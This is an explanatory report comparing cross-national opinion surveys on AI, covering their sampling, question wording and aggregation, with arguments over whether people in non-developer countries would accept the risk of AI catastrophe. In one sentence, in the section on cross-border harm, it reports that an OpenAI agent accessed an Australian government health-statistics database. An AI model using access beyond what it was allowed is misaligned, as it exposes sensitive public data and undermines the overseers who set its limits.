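# Cross-national survey evidence on acceptance of AI risks and benefits

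## The claim about the world's majority and the surveys used to test it

In a cross-national survey of opinion on artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask adults in many countries the same questions and compare their answers. Polling firms, universities and charities have run at least seven series of these surveys since 2019, covering subjects such as excitement, worry, jobs, trust and regulation. People in lower-income and Asian countries tend to answer more favourably than people in Western ones. This difference, the optimism gap, is relevant to an argument about who is allowed to put whom in danger.

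The argument is that companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), but a catastrophe caused by one of those systems would harm people everywhere, including those in countries that neither built the system nor had any say in whether to build it. Most of those people, it holds, would reject the risk if asked.

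Whatever such a refusal would imply about consent, the claim that most people would refuse is an empirical prediction about how several billion people would answer a question. Surveys are the obvious way to test it, but this is difficult because most pollsters have asked different questions.

### Non-developer countries and developing countries

A non-developer country is one where no company builds frontier AI, whether the country is rich, like Sweden and Australia, or poorer, like Kenya and Bangladesh. The term is easily confused with "developing country", a loose term for a country with a low or middle income. Researchers usually make that term precise by using the World Bank's income classes, which are based on gross national income per person.

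*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 25-country poll by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute. Only one of the 25, the United States, builds frontier AI. The World Bank classifies 15 of the other 24 as high-income countries, including Japan, Germany and Canada, and nine as middle-income, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Using only the nine to represent countries that build no frontier AI would leave out the other 15.

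Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American. Britain is a developer country if the criterion is where the researchers work, but not if it is who controls the developer. The choice makes little difference to any global total, since Britain has under 1% of the world's people.

The non-developer majority is the combined population of all these countries. The United States and China together have a little over a fifth of the world's people, which leaves nearly four-fifths. The definition doesn't mention income, but most of this majority lives in lower-income countries (India alone has more than three times as many people as the European Union), so opinion there matters a great deal to the claim.

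China needs to be treated separately because it develops frontier AI. It is the most optimistic country in the poll run by the market research firm Ipsos, and people often cite it as evidence that Asia, or the developing world, welcomes AI. But Chinese companies stand to profit from frontier AI, and the Chinese government has some power over how those companies proceed. Kenya and Indonesia have neither such companies nor such power, so Chinese enthusiasm cannot represent the views of the non-developer majority. Ipsos also supplied its 2025 figures for China to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), whose *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes in a footnote that they may be absent from Ipsos's own published reports. Two "global" figures from the same poll may therefore cover different sets of countries. Pew's list of 25 countries does not include China.

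### Catastrophe risk and general optimism

AI catastrophe risk is the probability that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. This definition excludes unemployment, fraud, biased decisions and wider inequality, however serious, but pollsters mostly ask about those harms. For example, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's largest AI survey so far, in which the headline questions concern jobs and economic inequality.

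General AI optimism means giving a favourable answer to a broad question about AI, such as whether it has more benefits than drawbacks. Acceptance of catastrophe risk means being willing to bear a stated probability of AI catastrophe in return for stated benefits. The original claim is about acceptance, but the big international survey series mostly measure general optimism. Much of the dispute is about whether general optimism is any evidence of acceptance.

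What respondents have in mind when they hear "AI" also matters. The polling company Gallup looked into this before adding AI questions to its World Poll, a survey of 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that interviewers in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom talked 48 people through draft questions in November and December 2025. Most took AI to mean chatbots, and some of the South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition, about computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped, so Gallup replaced it with a list of common uses and the names of tools familiar in each country. That was probably the right decision for a survey of so many countries, but it means that a favourable answer is primarily a favourable view of chatbots.

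### How pollsters choose and interview people

In a probability sample, nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew recruits its American panel this way. Recruiters draw households at random from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, write to them, and invite whichever adult has the next birthday. The weighted response rate at that stage is 12%. Of the respondents Pew then invites to join the panel, 74% agree, and 40% of those who agreed were still active in March 2026. Of the panelists Pew sampled that month, 87% completed the survey. Multiplied together, the four rates come to about 3%.

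Even in a probability sample, then, many of the people selected do not answer. Pew corrects for the missing people by weighting the sample to match the population on age, education, race, religion, party and many other characteristics. Because selection is random, nobody can volunteer, and the margin of sampling error (plus or minus 1.9 percentage points for 3,507 respondents) has a basis in probability theory.

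An online panel is a pool of internet users who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster typically fills quotas by age, sex and region from this pool. This is quick and cheap, and it lets a firm run the same survey in thirty countries within the same two weeks. But it excludes people without internet access and internet users who never signed up. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 47 countries online, and Stanford HAI points out that their respondents in Nigeria were more urban and better educated than the population. It is disputed how much of the optimism gap comes from samples like this.

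A sample can be interviewed online without being an online panel in this sense. Of Pew's 3,507 American respondents in March 2026, 3,377 answered online and 130 by telephone, but Pew had picked all of them by address.

Pollsters also differ in how they conduct the interview. A face-to-face interviewer can reach people who have no telephone or cannot read, but some respondents may be more polite to an interviewer in the room than they would be to a screen. In 2025 Pew used the telephone in 13 countries, a probability-based web panel in Australia, and face-to-face interviews in ten: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Apart from Israel, these are the survey's nine middle-income countries. Comparing richer and poorer publics in Pew's data therefore also means, very nearly, comparing telephone and face-to-face interviews.

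### How pollsters word the question

Ipsos asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with statements, such as that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The weakness of this format is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. The wording also leads people to think about consumer goods rather than the distant future.

In Pew's forced-choice question, respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. This format gives them no statement to simply agree with, but it does offer a middle answer. Many people choose a middle answer when they can, as Roser (2026) notes when comparing American polls in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.

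Gallup tried a starker choice in its test interviews, asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants engaged with this question more than with any other general one, but they resisted choosing between the two answers. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others wanted to answer separately for themselves and for other people, or for now and for later. Gallup dropped the choice and now asks a series of yes/no questions about whether AI makes the respondent feel happy, sad, worried and so on, so a person can report both happiness and worry.

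Survey results on "trust" in AI are especially easy to misread because pollsters use the word for different things. Gallup asks whether people trust AI to provide accurate information. Its senior scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell says in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) that this leaves out whether AI is safe, fair or likely to serve people's interests. The Melbourne researchers asked whether people would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. Pew asks whether respondents trust their own country, the European Union, the United States or China to regulate AI effectively.

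Finally, some percentages leave out part of the population. Gallup first asks people whether they have heard of AI, and those who have not skip the questions about use and attitudes. The share who expect AI to improve their daily lives, reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), is therefore a share of adults who have heard of AI. In a country where many people have not, it can differ considerably from the share of all adults who expect this improvement.

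### Three ways to make one number out of many countries

Suppose that in country $i$, with $N_i$ people, a share $p_i$ gives the favourable answer, and that there are $n$ countries. The country average is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$$

and it gives Singapore the same weight as India. The median is the middle value once the shares stand in order. The population-weighted share is

$$p_w = \frac{\sum_i N_i\,p_i}{\sum_i N_i}$$

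and in it each country counts in proportion to its number of people.

Suppose 70% of people are favourable in an imaginary country of 1,400 million, 40% in one of 80 million and 30% in one of 10 million. The country average is 47%, the median is 40% and the population-weighted share is 68%. A journalist could report either a minority or a two-thirds majority from the same interviews without making an arithmetical mistake.

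Testing a claim about most of humanity requires a population-weighted share, which pollsters rarely publish. Ipsos gives an average across countries, while Pew and Gallup give medians. In Pew's 2025 survey, 16 of the 25 countries are high-income, which pulls the median towards opinion in rich countries, although India has more people than all 16 combined. Pew also takes a separate median for each answer, so the medians need not add up to 100, and the median country on one answer may be far from the median on another.

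### The main series

Seven series supply most of the evidence.

| Series and organiser | Countries (people) | Dates | Mode | Central question on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Monitor, Ipsos | 32 (23,532) | March to April 2026 | Online panels | Agree or disagree: more benefits than drawbacks |
| Global Attitudes Survey, Pew | 25 (28,333 outside the US) | January to April 2025; US in March and June | Telephone, face-to-face, web | More concerned, more excited, or equally both |
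| Global Attitudes Survey, Pew | 37 (about 42,000) | February to May 2026 | Telephone, face-to-face, web | Concern and excitement; effect on jobs and inequality |
| World Poll, Gallup with Microsoft | 37 so far, of more than 140 | 2026 | Mainly telephone and face-to-face | Yes/no feelings about AI; expected effect on daily life and country |
| Trust in AI, University of Melbourne and KPMG | 47 (48,340) | November 2024 to January 2025 | Online | Trust in AI systems and use of them |
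| Digital Societies module, ISSP | 29 | 2024 module | Varies by country | Views of digital technology, including AI |
| Public First | 15 (over 18,000) | Published June 2026 | Not given | Will AI make society better or worse? |
| World Risk Poll, Lloyd's Register Foundation | Over 120 | 2019 and 2021 | Telephone and face-to-face | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country over 20 years? |

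The Ipsos series has run every year since 2022, which makes it the most useful for trends, but its set of countries has changed. Pew's has too. The 2026 round added countries including Bangladesh, Ghana, Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, so its medians cover a different set of countries from the 2025 medians. The figure of about 42,000 comes from a report on another subject in the same round, Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), whose medians cover 36 countries and exclude the United States. Pew asked its American panel about AI separately, from 22 to 28 June, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

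*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents the first batch of Gallup's results. Around a hundred countries are still to be reported, so any global figure from this batch is provisional. Once complete, the survey should be the best single source on the non-developer majority, because no other current series covers nearly as many of the countries where that majority lives.

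The remaining three surveys are less familiar. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a consortium of national research teams that add a shared set of questions to their own surveys. Public First is a British research firm, unconnected with the American political group Public First Action. GZERO Media's (2026) account of its poll lists eight advanced and seven emerging economies but does not give the interview method. Respondents also picked their top concerns for the next five years from a list that included AI development. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissions the World Risk Poll from Gallup. Its AI question predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so most respondents had never used a chatbot of that kind.

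People who know these polls well still disagree about the original claim. Some think the non-developer majority would refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe, whatever they think of AI as a product. Others think the majority would accept it, because they expect more from the technology than Western publics do and have more to gain. A third group thinks nobody can tell from the existing polls, because pollsters have not measured considered views of the risk.

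## The case that most of the world would refuse the risk

People who expect most non-developers to refuse the risk often start from everyday dangers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back seat whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and the family says no. Häggström compares this with an AI company deciding whether to release a new model. There, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater on both sides, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be more careful than the driver. Whether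 the greater stakes do so is debatable, since a technology that cured most diseases would be worth much more than five minutes.

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, accused governments of a dereliction of duty for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He believes that the heads of the main companies would each like to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader.

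Campaigners are demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The institute now counts 71,390 signatures. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

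At the launch, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. But *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) shows that the poll behind this remark covered only Americans. Of those polled, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. These results come from the country that leads AI development and do not show what people in Nigeria or Vietnam would say.

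### Not being asked, and saying no

Aguirre's remark combines a normative claim, that developers wrong people by endangering them without permission, with an empirical one, that those people would refuse permission if asked.

Imposing the risk from AI on people without their consent can be wrong even if most of them would have accepted it. Suppose a surgeon tries an experimental procedure on an unconscious patient in the middle of a routine operation. The surgeon has done something wrong even if the patient would have agreed beforehand. Similarly, if every adult in Indonesia were happy with the risk from frontier AI, it would still be true that nobody had asked them. So enthusiasm for AI in polls doesn't refute the complaint about consent.

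A refusal would not settle the matter either, because it is unclear whose refusal should count. In medicine each patient has a veto, but if each person had a veto over projects that affect everyone, a single objector could stop any of them. Häggström accepts that technological progress would then stop. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that any weaker arrangement should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, though he sees neither condition met anywhere at present.

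Even such elections would do little for the non-developer majority, since a vote in Kenya does not bind a company in California. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes governments outside the superpowers as being in the same position. They can neither compete in the race to superintelligence nor halt it alone, yet they face the extinction risk too. Access to their markets is one of their few means of pressure. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, calls on every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

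Officials from non-developer countries have also made the normative claim. In September 2025 Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned the UN Security Council of "digital colonialism", according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that at another Security Council session, a year after Mohamud's speech, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". It also quotes her Bangladeshi counterpart, Khalilur Rahman, who asked who benefits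 from AI and who bears its risks.

These speakers want a share in the decisions, and some want a share in the technology, but they did not ask for a halt. In the same speech, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing power. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closest to a collective demand for restraint. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted the declaration on 21 September, but neither the United States nor China signed it. Its signatories insist on human control, but they also say that AI can improve lives and strengthen economies. In any case, governments do not always share their publics' opinions.

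### The prediction as an argument

The claim that people would refuse rests on three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere, whoever built the system.
2. The gains from frontier AI go mainly to its developers and to rich countries.
3. People reject large risks that others impose on them and that bring them little.
4. Therefore, most of the non-developer majority would refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe.

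Polls can directly test only premise 3 and the conclusion, because only these are about what people want. The first two premises are about technology (whether a catastrophe would spread) and economics (who gains). Pollsters can still find out whether people believe those premises, which matters because respondents answer according to their beliefs.

The conclusion could therefore mean that people would refuse given what they know now, or that they would refuse if they understood the danger as the argument's proponents do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American AI researchers who want a worldwide ban, rely on the second version. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence would be global suicide, and that if most of the world understood this, few countries would want to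 break a treaty.

That version is easy to defend, since hardly anyone would accept what they took to be certain death. But the dispute then becomes whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger and whether other people would come to agree with them. An ordinary opinion poll can't test either question. A researcher would have to give respondents the arguments on both sides before asking them.

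### Harm that crosses borders

The first of the three premises has the widest support. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and that individual countries cannot contain them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, agreed that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people manage it poorly, in a speech quoted in AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

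On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident is an example, though not a catastrophic one, of a frontier system causing trouble in a country that does not build such systems.

US President Donald Trump, by contrast, dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". He disputes the probability of a catastrophe, which doesn't affect premise 1, since that premise only describes who would suffer if one happened. But if he were right that the probability is negligible, the argument would fail at premise 3, because people routinely accept tiny risks from other people's activities.

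### Who gains

*The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence, explains the second premise. It argues that the risks fall on all humanity while "the benefits would be concentrated in the US and/or China", because whichever country built superintelligence first would prevent others from following. When a reader asked why a superintelligence would obey its makers, the signatory replied that the essay assumed they would keep control, and agreed that losing it was the primary risk. On this account, people in other countries would be risking everything for a benefit that would be small even if the makers kept control.

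Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). Microsoft attributes the gap to unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity.

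Many Americans expect AI to drive countries further apart. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, respondents said what they thought AI would do to the gap between rich and poor countries:

| Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Increase the gap | 51% |
| Decrease the gap | 7% |
| Not make much difference | 16% |
| Not sure | 25% |

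The question is fairly well designed. Its forced-choice format avoids acquiescence bias, and the Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire rotated the order of "increase" and "decrease". A quarter of people chose "not sure", probably because it was an explicit option. The expectation is more common among people with a bachelor's degree (62%) than those without (46%), and among Democrats (60%) than Republicans (45%). It is also more common among AI chatbot users (55%) than non-users (47%), so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the result.

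The survey's main weakness for this argument is that it asked people in a country that develops AI what they expect to happen to others. Pew's 37-country survey covers economic inequality, but Pew has published results for the question about the gap between countries only for the United States, and no pollster appears to have asked it in a country that doesn't develop AI. Nobody knows, then, whether Kenyans or Bangladeshis expect AI to leave their countries further behind.

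Poor countries could still gain from AI even if the gap between them and rich countries widens. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated that, under the right conditions, AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade, or about 0.4% a year. If rich countries grew by more than that, the gap would widen, but Africans would still become better off. The World Bank is far more hopeful, and has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix their shortages of electricity, connectivity and skills. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) suggests that forecasts might differ so much because the effect of AI depends on what is holding poor countries back and whether AI helps with that.

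Premise 3 is about how much people gain, so the IMF's and World Bank's estimates matter more to it than the size of the gap. "Little" is a fair description if the IMF is right, but clearly not if the World Bank is. The premise also fits rich non-developer countries badly. Swedes and Australians can expect many of the benefits Americans get, so an argument that they would refuse the risk has to rest on its size or on the fact that they have no say in it.

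### How much risk people would refuse

Premise 3 has some support from research on involuntary risk, but it depends heavily on what "large" means. Häggström himself would not object to a one-in-10³⁰ chance of disaster, which is far below the risk of crossing a street. Each person has an acceptable-risk threshold somewhere above that figure, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still prefer that the technology go ahead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this threshold the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, on the grounds that AI might save humanity from other dangers. The "technological cage" essay might also allow some risk for similar reasons, provided that everyone shared the benefits.

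Häggström doesn't specify his own threshold, but he says it is well below the current danger, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying a threshold to one product at a time. If each new model carried a 2% chance of ending humanity, the total risk would pass 50% by the 35th release. A pollster who asked only about the next model could therefore find that people accept its risk, even though they would be horrified by the risk of the whole series.

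The prediction that most people would refuse the risk depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Two people with the same limit on the risk they would accept could give opposite answers if one thinks the chance is one in five and the other thinks it is one in a million.

### The charge of projection

An obvious objection is that all this projects a Western worry onto everyone else. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that developing countries hope AI will let them skip whole stages of technological development. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs. AAI*, an account of a summit attended by African policymakers, focuses on practical applications, including a new Rwandan centre to spread AI in healthcare, farming and education. Activists critical of the industry often have other aims too. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement*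 (July 2026), for example, called for an approach to AI led by the global South and based on rights and development.

Proponents can reply that the worry isn't exclusively Western. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examined what global South countries could do about catastrophic risk from AI. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told the BRICS summit of emerging economies in September 2026 that technology must never move beyond people's capacity to control it. Loss of human control was among the most common concerns in a 15-country poll reported by GZERO Media, though anxiety varied between countries.

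This reply has limits. The title of Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues' *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) suggests that they thought those countries did not yet care enough. Ramaphosa took his warnings largely from American developers, as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) shows, and he also said that people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". A worry that begins in California may be correct, but that does not show that people in Lagos or Dhaka share it.

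A better reply is that the objectors confuse two technologies. Aguirre accepts that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, and objects to the race to build systems smarter than humans. A Kenyan farmer could want an app that diagnoses crop disease and still refuse to let an American company risk her life. If many people hold both views, favourable answers about AI products are evidence neither for nor against the prediction, and proponents would still need to ask people whether they accept the risk.

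Yudkowsky and Soares could give a third reply, that people who welcome the technology don't understand what it would do. That may be true, but anyone who uses it to explain away every favourable answer makes the prediction untestable, unless they say in advance what answer from well-informed respondents would change their mind.

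## The case that lower-income and Asian publics would accept it

The family in Häggström's taxi would save only five minutes by jumping the gap. If they were rushing a child with a severe asthma attack to the hospital, the parents might well tell the driver to make the jump. Those who expect most people, who don't develop AI, to accept its risks think that much of the world resembles this second family. Someone who can't get a diagnosis, a good teacher or a decent wage has more to lose from delay than a well-off Swede does, and could reasonably tolerate more danger to avoid that delay.

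Surveys have found that some lower-income and Asian publics are the most enthusiastic about AI in the world, so the claim that they would accept its risks is more than a guess. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient should follow the patient's own views, as far as they are known, rather than their own. Western campaigners who say that Indians or Nigerians would refuse the risk can be criticised for substituting their own views, since Indians and Nigerians like AI much more than the campaigners' neighbours do.

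The argument could conclude that lower-income and Asian publics would accept the risk, or only that nobody may say they refuse it without asking them about it. The polls support the second, more modest conclusion much more strongly.

### Enthusiasm by country

In the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 85% agreed, as did 80% in India, 77% in Indonesia and 74% in Thailand, compared with 38% in the United States and 34% in Canada. Similarly, 79% in India and 76% in Indonesia agreed that such products make them excited, compared with 33% in the United States and 26% in Canada. According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more enthusiastic, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous.

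Expectations for the economy follow the same pattern. In an Ipsos (2026) comparison of countries around the Pacific and their neighbours, 77% of people in China and 65% in India expected growing use of AI to improve their economy. In Canada, 14% expected improvement, and in Australia and New Zealand more people expected harm than improvement. In Malaysia, however, people see strong gains in their own productivity but have mixed views on the wider economic benefits, according to Ipsos' *Asia leads the world in AI optimism* (2026).

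The pattern doesn't depend on China, which itself develops frontier AI. Public First left China out of its 15-country poll and still found a wide gap. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, rank the countries by the share of people who think AI will make society better minus the share who think it will make society worse. Nigeria came top, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, all non-developer countries. The United States (the leading developer) and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. These results count against the view that enthusiastic rich countries are imposing AI on reluctant poor ones.

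*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies, as classified by the IMF. Among the 17 emerging economies, trust ranged from 41% in Poland to 79% in Nigeria. When asked how far they "accept/approve" the use of AI, 84% of people in emerging economies accepted it at least moderately, compared with 65% in advanced ones. The question covered AI in general and uses such as healthcare and hiring but did not mention catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether people would accept that risk. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped to fund the study, though the university team ran it independently.

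A forced-choice question that mentions the risks avoids acquiescence bias. Ipsos asked one for Google in September and October 2025, in an online poll of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Respondents said whether they were excited about AI's possibilities or concerned about its risks, and could give either answer outright or in a mixed form.

| Country | Excited | Mostly excited, somewhat concerned | Mostly concerned, somewhat excited | Concerned |
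|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 36% | 44% | 15% | 5% |
| India | 31% | 38% | 22% | 9% |
| Mexico | 26% | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| South Korea | 19% | 46% | 28% | 6% |
| Brazil | 27% | 34% | 24% | 14% |
| Singapore | 11% | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 34% | 29% | 26% |
| Japan | 10% | 34% | 31% | 24% |
| France | 11% | 32% | 30% | 27% |
| Canada | 8% | 26% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 6% | 27% | 34% | 32% |

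The first two columns combined show that 80% of Nigerians and 69% of Indians leaned towards excitement, compared with 33% of Americans. Because the question reminded people of the risks and offered no neutral answer, it is better evidence than the AI Monitor that the enthusiasm is real. Still, only a minority in each country was excited without reservation, and the largest group in Nigeria was excited and somewhat concerned. Google, which sells AI products, paid for the poll and has released only some of the findings.

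Most of these respondents answered online, and Ipsos (2026) describes its Indian sample as urban and of a higher socio-economic class. Gallup, which also reaches people offline, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, as Chalfant reports. But in 2025, Pew Research Center found no country where more than three in ten adults were mainly excited.

### More hope, but nearly as much worry

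People in emerging and advanced economies differ more in their hopes about AI than in their fears. Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how strongly they felt each of three emotions about AI, and counted those who felt each one at least moderately.

| Emotion | Emerging economies | Advanced economies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 82% | 61% | +21 points |
| Excited | 74% | 51% | +23 points |
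| Worried | 56% | 64% | −8 points |

Most people in emerging economies are worried about AI. They are only slightly less worried than people in rich countries, and far more hopeful.

Support for AI from people who also worry about it helps the case for acceptance, because they have at least some drawbacks in mind and think the benefits are worth it. If people in Nigeria and India liked AI only because they had never thought about its dangers, their enthusiasm would not show how much danger they would put up with.

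However, the same study asked a question closer to such a trade-off, and the answers give the case less support. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that half of people in emerging economies believe the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. This gap of about 12 points is smaller than the 18 points for trust or the 19 for acceptance of AI's use. More importantly, half of the people in emerging economies did not say that the benefits outweigh the risks. The survey asked about risks such as job loss, cyberattacks, misinformation and loss of privacy. If only half think AI is worth those risks, it would be surprising if many more thought it worth a serious chance of extinction.

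People can also be enthusiastic about AI while growing more uneasy about it. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points, the largest increase of any country in the Ipsos series, while the share who said it excited them rose by only two points, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

### Countries that do not fit

Japan is the obvious exception in Asia. In the Google poll, 44% of Japanese respondents leaned towards excitement, between the shares in France and the United Kingdom. Gillespie and colleagues found that only Finland and Japan had trust levels below 30%. They also found that 37% of Japanese respondents were excited about AI and 70% were worried. Ipsos, however, found in its AI Monitor that Japan was low on both excitement and nervousness. Part of the disagreement could be because Gillespie and colleagues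 counted moderate worry as worry.

Other answers in the Google poll suggest that many Japanese people are unimpressed by AI. Asked how AI was affecting the way people learn, 25% of Japanese respondents said it had no impact and 9% said the impact was negative, compared with 6% and 30% of Americans. Japanese respondents were also more likely to say they had not used an AI tool in the past year (46%, compared with 29% of Americans).

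South Korea and Singapore are as rich as much of Western Europe and noticeably keener on AI. In South Korea 65% leaned towards excitement, compared with 56% in Singapore. Only 6% of South Koreans were concerned outright, about the same as in Nigeria. But excitement did not always come with trust. In the Melbourne study, most Singaporeans were willing to trust AI systems and most South Koreans were not, although 75% of South Koreans were excited. The study also found exceptions in Europe, where more than half of Norwegians and Spaniards trust AI, a larger share than in Poland, which the IMF counts as an emerging economy.

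Brazil can look enthusiastic about AI or middling, depending on the question. It was among the four most positive countries in the Public First poll, and 61% of Brazilians leaned towards excitement in the Google poll. But in the Melbourne survey, 75% said they were worried, and 44% said the benefits outweighed the risks, about halfway between the averages for advanced and emerging economies.

"Lower-income and Asian" and "Western" are therefore only rough labels for the two sides of the optimism gap. In the Google poll, the United States and Canada were about ten points below the next most negative country, France. India was 36 points ahead of the United States but only 22 ahead of Germany, and Poland was level with Singapore. Part of the gap therefore comes from unusual pessimism in North America. Reports often use the United States or Canada for comparison, which makes the gap look bigger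 than it would with Germany or Italy.

### Why people in these countries might be keener

Whether the gap shows a willingness to accept risk depends on its cause. People who favour AI because they badly need what it offers might accept a good deal of risk to get it. Support is much weaker evidence of that willingness if it comes from being young or liking new gadgets. Most of the proposed explanations are guesses, but researchers have tested one, the age of the population, fairly directly, and they have indirect evidence for another, that AI does more for people in poorer countries.

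Nicole Gillespie, who led the Melbourne study, favours the second explanation. According to Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, she attributes the higher trust to the greater relative benefits and opportunities that AI offers people in emerging economies, and to its growing role in their economic development. The study presents this only as a possible reason.

Some of the study's data fit this explanation. In emerging economies, 82% of people said they had experienced or observed benefits from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. People who expected or had seen benefits were also more likely to accept AI's use, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.63 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the influence could run the other way, since people who already like AI are probably quicker to notice its benefits. The questions also didn't measure how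 much better AI is than whatever people had before. The closest hint is on fairness, which showed one of the widest differences. In emerging economies, 66% of people had seen AI make things fairer, for example by reducing human bias, compared with 43% in advanced ones. Perhaps AI is more attractive to people who are used to unfair officials or employers, but the researchers did not test this.

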